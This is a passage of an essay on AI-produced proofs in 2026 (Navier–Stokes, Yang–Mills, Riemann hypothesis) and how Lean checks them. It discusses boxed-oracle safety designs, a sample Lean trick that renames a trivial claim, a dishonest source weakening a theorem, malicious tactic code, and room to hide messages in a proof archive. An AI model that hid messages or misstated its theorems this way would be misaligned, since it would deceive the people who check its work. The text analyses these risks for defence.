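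Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that Lean has checked one proof while mathematicians have spent their time trying to read the other.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which some equation has no solution, then states an obvious identity about 1/(*n* + 1). If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, it always has a solution in natural numbers, so the identity refers to a number that doesn't exist. But Lean's command for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean accepts the identity. For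 more complicated equations, no program can always tell whether *n* exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

This result limits what anyone can promise about arbitrary texts, but it is less of an obstacle for a particular paper. A translator who isn't sure that *n* exists can ask the author for a proof, and a careful author will have included one.

Mistranslated statements have been a more serious problem in practice. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at one of the books. Meta counted 56 per cent of its statements as formalised, but the user could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check the translations. The Navier–Stokes proof differed from the paper only in how it reached the theorem. But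 because the textbook's statements were themselves mistranslated, Lean's checks showed nothing about the mathematics in the book.

### Five physicists and a million lines of Lean

The Navier–Stokes problem is fairly easy to state formally because it concerns functions, derivatives and integrals, which Mathlib already defines. OpenAI's next major claim was about the Yang–Mills problem, which is much harder to state. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. But mathematicians had never shown that the quantum version of the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving this and also proving that the theory has a "mass gap", which means that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

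The mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes OpenAI's announcement of 26 October in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The company's models had written a proof of existence on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Because the work was so long and complex, OpenAI held it back until the Lean formalisation was complete on 16 October. OpenAI was now treating the formal proof as a condition for making the claim.

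The same announcement also included a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle around in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve certain logical problems. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned each of the three results to a group of outside experts, whom it called shepherds. They were to check the proof, write an explanation that people could follow, trace the earlier work it relied on and decide how to release the material. OpenAI published the AI's output for the Kakeya and exponential time results immediately, but gave the Yang–Mills proof only to the shepherds.

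The five Yang–Mills shepherds were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov, Arthur Jaffe and David Gross. Jaffe had co-written the official statement of the problem, and Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the code agreed with the written argument.

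On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean, according to Mint. They withheld the 1,147-page written argument, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported the release but complained that a piece was still missing.

At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read the code. The physicists could finish in two weeks because they had to understand only the final theorem and the definitions it uses, not the proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres, without a formal version. A panel of referees worked on it for years and then reported that they were only 99 per cent certain it was correct.

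### Whether the theorem is the one announced

The physicists' part of the work proved necessary. In a later statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "initially a bit too weak", because it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

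A theorem about a quantum theory could be too weak. A theory in which particles never affect one another satisfies the usual axioms, and physicists have known how to build one for decades. If a formal statement required only that some theory satisfy those axioms, this one would be enough to prove it, just as a program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only sorted output. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory would notice the problem.

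With Alice's proof oracle, people choose the theorem before the machine starts work. Here OpenAI, which wanted people to accept the claim, also supplied the formal theorem. There is no sign that it weakened the theorem on purpose, but a dishonest source in the same position could prove a weaker statement and describe it as the stronger one.

Even after the physicists' tests, people disagreed about how much OpenAI had proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objected to the company's suggestion that it had solved part of the Millennium problem. The problem's official statement, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the proof also establishes properties of the resulting theory, such as a mass gap and the axioms.

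Compactness guarantees that some selection of terms from a sequence approaches a limit, but it doesn't determine which limit or whether there is only one. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on stays between −1 and 1, so a general theorem guarantees such a selection. The odd-numbered terms give a limit of 1, and the even-numbered terms give −1. Mathematicians construct a quantum theory in much the same way, by looking for a limit of a series of approximations. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper that accompanied the Lean proof acknowledges that it doesn't prove a mass gap or show that the limit is unique when space becomes infinitely large.

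Woit called OpenAI's claim "extremely misleading". Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", although he doubted that it would change how physicists work and guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off. Neither suggested that Lean had accepted an invalid proof. They disagreed about how important the theorem was, which Lean cannot check.

The press release went further and promised a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all known particles. When the remaining documents came out, Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory they described had nothing to do with the Standard Model, because it lacked the Higgs field that gives particles their mass. He considered the physicists' assessments of this material highly incomplete. The physicists had released it with a warning that they had not yet assessed it.

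Their decision to withhold documents had been controversial from the start. A group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up to advise it on releasing results called for immediate publication. Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay, arguing that readers should receive a result together with an account of what it does and does not establish. They had found that the theorem was weak and that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, and both faults support their argument. But they accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and on 25 November they released everything they had.

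### Proofs that teach little

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a statement titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal" of understanding, and warned that producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. James Maynard, who signed the statement, told NPR that people had found it very difficult to get any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof.

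OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in full, but for the first few weeks mathematicians learned little more from it than they would have from Alice's one-bit box. They knew that a smooth force can make the equations break down but could not easily say why. They had learned more, and sooner, from the unit distance result because it came with a companion paper.

At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many mathematicians criticised AI laboratories for flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers while keeping other results secret. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, said that the laboratories were doing only one part of the job, Hindustan Times reports. Buckmaster admitted that his own results were not well written either. He blamed OpenAI's haste, which he said had forced him to publish early.

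Some of the critics expected the Navier–Stokes proof to become useful in time. Gómez-Serrano thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". On 21 September OpenAI announced the advisory group that would later press for the Yang–Mills documents. Its members included the Fields medallist Martin Hairer. The group was to help review and explain new results, but NPR notes that it would have no say in how fast the company pursued them. If an AI can produce a major proof in four days and people need months to understand it, explanations will fall further behind the proofs even if the group does its work well.

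A formal proof does at least help people decide what to study. Woit dismissed most of OpenAI's physics as "slop", but conceded in the comments on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that mathematics is different, because readers of an AI-written paper with a Lean-checked proof of something new and important know that it contains something worthwhile and may be willing to work to find it. He had been much less interested in a rival claim by Alpöge and Ethan Sussman to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, because their argument ran to tens of thousands of pages that nobody had checked.

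By Woit's account, within hours of the code for OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof appearing, several groups were using AI agents to turn it back into prose, and they published the results while the official 1,147 pages were still secret. This may be the quickest way to get a readable proof, but it adds another translation that Lean can't check. Somebody would still have to confirm that the new text describes the argument in the code, as Bastounis and colleagues had warned about Navier–Stokes.

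## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof accepted on machine checking, November 2026

In 2010 Christiano imagined asking a hostile genie for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in Yudkowsky's dialogue Alice wanted to put the same problem to her sealed box. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. By the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had accepted the proof, although nobody had read it in full.

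The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Riemann conjectured that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any large number is close to the estimate given by a standard formula. For primes up to a million, the formula gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error there is at most about 550, and it implies similar limits for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

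### Six weeks with Claude

According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge said serious work began on 6 October and the decisive idea came on 15 November. A day later, he and Claude had extended the argument to a generalised version of the hypothesis, which covers Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

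Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated 100 times, there are at most ten solutions. Detecting repeats requires derivatives, a tool from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge wrote that he found a chain of transformations to use instead, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

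He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had contributed and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Specialists agreed, and one told the reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously.

Alpöge also wrote in the note that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said this was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The false figure was in the note's prose, which a proof checker does not check, so it had no effect on the theorem.

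### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published four questions on his Xena Project blog for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: is the formal statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

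Lean users had been discussing such questions for more than a year. After an AI system named Gauss produced a long proof about prime numbers, Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, pointed out that even if a project compiled, used only the standard axioms and passed a second check, people would still have to ask whether the statement was correct and whether the AI had exploited a bug. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), Kim Morrison suggested that anyone publishing an AI-generated proof put the bare claim in its own file, with no special notation, few or no new definitions, and no imports from outside Mathlib.

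The Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's questions one by one in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the joint statement they published on 21 November. They answered the first by pointing to a definition that was already in Mathlib:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
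```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to return something for every input. The same convention makes 3 − 5 equal 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

This is short enough to check by eye, except for `riemannZeta`, which rests on many other definitions. A reader doesn't have to go through them all, because Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it has a derivative everywhere except at 1. A standard theorem shows that only one function has both properties, the one Riemann wrote about. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)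 who kept a public log of the checks, also looked at whether he could use the new theorem to prove other claims known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

The communities could finish in a day largely because the definition already existed. OpenAI's Yang–Mills code was about a seventeenth as long, but it took the physicists two weeks because there was no agreed formal statement of the claim.

### Compiling the library and comparing the theorem

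Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors and obtained the same export file, which contains the raw proof. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of the library's modules. Lean compiles a file with a warning if it contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, so he also checked the axioms. The library's five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

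Even a complete proof with the right axioms can be a proof of something else. A dishonest author could write this:

```
namespace Trick
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := True
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
end Trick
```

The second line gives the name "Riemann hypothesis" to a claim that is true by definition, and the third line proves that claim. Lean accepts the file, and the theorem looks right to anyone who reads only the third line. In a library of 17 million lines, a false definition like this could be almost anywhere.

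To rule this out, the communities followed Morrison's advice and wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in that file. According to the page for one of them, `comparator`, on Lean's package index, Reservoir, a successful run guarantees that the theorem matches the reference statement, that it uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the untrusted code cannot break out of its restricted environment.

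The Lean manual reserves such precautions for "high risk scenarios", such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards, and "unaligned AI". Lean's developers had thus come to plan for much the same adversary as Christiano's genie.

### Several checkers and an export with nothing to run

Compiling a Lean library means running some of its code, because authors can write their own tactics. Malicious code could then interfere with the checker or the computer. To answer the last of Buzzard's questions, the communities therefore used the export file, which lists the steps of the proof as plain data. A checker reads this file without running any of the author's code.

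Lean's official kernel accepted the export, and so did several independent checkers written in other programming languages. According to Sutherland's log, the checker nanoda, written in Rust, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A person who spent ten seconds on each line of the source code would need about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work.

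Independent programs don't help if the mistake is in Lean's logic, because every program that follows the same faulty rules will accept the same false proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this with formal proofs that neither can accept a false theorem if set theory is sound. Nearly all of mathematics already depends on that assumption. A proof about a checker doesn't normally cover the processor that runs it, so there is still a reason to use different machines and programs.

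According to *Гипотеза Римана*, a Russian news report, Sutherland was still running two checks when he updated his log on 22 November. One was an end-to-end test, and the other was a rerun of the full export through Lean's official kernel, which the communities had already reported as successful. Another program, lean4lean, had accepted every module, although five passed only after he raised the limit on computation steps. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* adds that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

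On the day of the announcement, before the communities had reported, the Fields Medallist James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent" confident, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Hales's referees had needed years to become equally sure of his proof about stacking spheres. After the checks, Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at approximately zero, Xataka reports. This judgement about the theorem is reasonable, because it would be wrong only if all the checkers shared a flaw or if there were an error in a definition that many experts had studied.

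Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that day, stronger than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI. Outsiders could not fully check that paper at first because a data file was missing. Alpöge and Buckmaster's record gave people reason to expect the paper was correct, but a checker cannot approve a proof when part of the certificate is missing. By contrast, the Riemann library's only direct dependency was Mathlib, so anyone with a large enough computer could check all of it.

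### What the old designs would have kept back

This case had every protection against a false theorem that Alice had. People had fixed the statement before the search began, and the checkers' verdict did not depend on whether Alpöge or Claude was honest. These protections mattered because the source had a stake in the result. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge published the proof the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Readers had good reason to be wary of a spectacular claim from the company that week, but they didn't have to decide whether to trust the company.

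But hardly anything limited the machine's influence on people. Alice's verifier would have released one bit and destroyed the proof. Alpöge released an archive that IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* puts at roughly 239 million bytes, which is about 1.9 billion bits. If an author could freely choose one in every thousand of those bits without invalidating the proof, the archive could hide a text of about 240,000 characters, the length of a short novel.

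There is no evidence that Claude hid anything in the proof, and the calculation shows only how much room there was to do so. But mathematicians want to study the proof and learn new ideas from it, as a hostile author would want them to. The export file protects checkers from malicious code, but it doesn't protect readers from being misled by any ideas the proof may contain. It was also produced after compilation, so it couldn't protect the people who first built the library. They ran code that an AI had helped write, and any protection they had came from their own precautions.

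Claude was not boxed during the search either. Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks, choosing which approaches to pursue and reading its suggestions as they came. Christiano's and Alice's designs were meant to prevent this sort of conversation. Claude might not have found the proof without Alpöge, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge's involvement doesn't weaken the proof, but it does mean the case shows little about what an isolated oracle could do.

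A proof filter also does not restrict how the machine looks for its proof. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an AI that, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing equipment to improve its chances. Every checker used in November would have accepted that AI's proof too. Alice's sealed chamber was supposed to deal with this danger separately, and much of her argument with Bob is about whether it could.

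### Yudkowsky on enriched uranium

Yudkowsky had given Bob the argument that a box able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would do almost nothing to save the world, but he took the real proof seriously. In a post that Understanding AI quotes, he wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the announcement to a private company reporting that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent.

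Uranium enriched to 15 per cent isn't suitable for an ordinary nuclear weapon, which typically uses about 90 per cent, but most of the work of getting to 90 per cent is already done. The comparison suggests that Claude is not yet the most dangerous kind of AI but that its makers have come most of the way. This is consistent with what Bob says, because the ability to find the proof is a warning about what the same machine, or the next one, could do elsewhere, even if the proof itself is harmless and of little use against the danger from AI.

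How strong a warning the proof gives depends on how far the model's ability extends. Understanding AI considers the possibility that the skill behind the proof doesn't carry over to much outside mathematics and coding, so that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof alone can't settle whether the skill is that narrow. Few other tasks have the exact goals and automatic checking that helped AI companies train models on mathematics. But Alpöge reported that Claude combined methods from fields he did not know well, which looks more like general research ability than practice on one kind of exercise.

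### A proof that nobody has read

For about a year and a half before the announcement, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel if an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but no person could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers, which are useful because nobody was yet defending or attacking a particular company.

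Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not consider 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody could read a proof of the hypothesis. De Moura, who created Lean, thought the same output would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, provided that people checked the statement and several kernels verified the proof. People could then study it in parts. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that if a proof is unreadable only because it is badly explained, mathematicians will work to improve the explanation, perhaps with help from AI. If the argument is too complicated for anyone to follow in a lifetime, he said, it will make them surer of something they already believed but change little else.

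Nobody knows yet which of Litt's descriptions fits. Alpöge said that he had not tried to keep the argument short and expected most of it to be unnecessary. That favours the hopeful view, as does Rubinstein's early draft of an explanation for other mathematicians. But 60,000 pages is far more than a person could master, and experts could not understand the outline in the note.

Some later critics went further than Ellenberg. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the result to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a triumph of engineering but not of mountaineering.

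Both objections are about what mathematics is for, and neither gives anyone a reason to doubt the theorem. Someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the machine-checked proof. Under McCarthy's view that being checkable by a program is part of what it means to be a proof, Alpöge's library would clearly count as one. De Toffoli and Duede would not count it as a proof, even if they agreed with McCarthy on every fact about it.

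Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. The mathematician David Holmes pointed out to Quanta Magazine that an author normally answers questions about a paper and takes the blame for its mistakes. Taking the blame matters much less here, because readers can use Lean to check for mistakes themselves. But Lean can't answer questions about the paper, and for now nobody else can either.

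Conrad's former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo had spent almost 12 years on his own proof. He worked without AI, partly because he feared that a model might pass on his ideas without crediting him. After Alpöge's announcement, Masullo released his unfinished draft of about 900 pages. Conrad considered it credible and saw no major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission.

The hypothesis therefore had two claimed proofs on the same day, by completely different methods. Specialists could be almost certain that Alpöge's proof was right, although nobody could explain it. They could not yet say whether Masullo's was right, but they could discuss its ideas with him. No program has checked his draft. If it holds up, mathematicians may learn from it why the hypothesis is true.

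### The prize and the practical effects by December

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The prize also requires general acceptance by mathematicians, so machine checking alone was not enough, as with Navier–Stokes. The institute acknowledged the announcement in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which describes the hypothesis as the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historically significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By December he had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the $1 million, and said that the institute had drawn up its rules "in a pre-AI era".

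The clearest effect was within mathematics. Hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, prove results on the assumption that the hypothesis or its generalised version is true. The results that assume only what Alpöge's library proves became unconditional at once, without anyone having to understand his argument, while those that assume the hypothesis for broader families of L-functions remained conditional. Alice's one-bit box would have been just as good as the full proof for the results that became unconditional, because they depend only on the theorem being true.

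Testing for prime numbers is one example of why so little changed outside mathematics. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that a fast test for primes never makes a mistake if the generalised hypothesis is true. The test tries a series of small numbers, and a later result put the limit at twice the square of the natural logarithm of the number being tested, or about 950,000 for a number with 300 digits. The new theorem gives Miller's test a complete guarantee, but hardly anyone was waiting for it, because working software has long used a version that tries a few dozen numbers at random. With 40 of them, a number that isn't prime passes less than once in 10²⁴ attempts. Mathematicians also found a reasonably fast test in 2002 that depends on no unproved assumption.

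Engineers never needed a proof to act as if the hypothesis were true. Anyone who could have used it to break a code or speed up a program could have written the program without a proof and tested whether it worked. IBTimes Australia reported on the day of the announcement that the result had no immediate practical applications. Anthropic announced new cryptography research shortly afterwards, but GeekWeek Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* presents it as a further discovery, not as a use of the Riemann proof.
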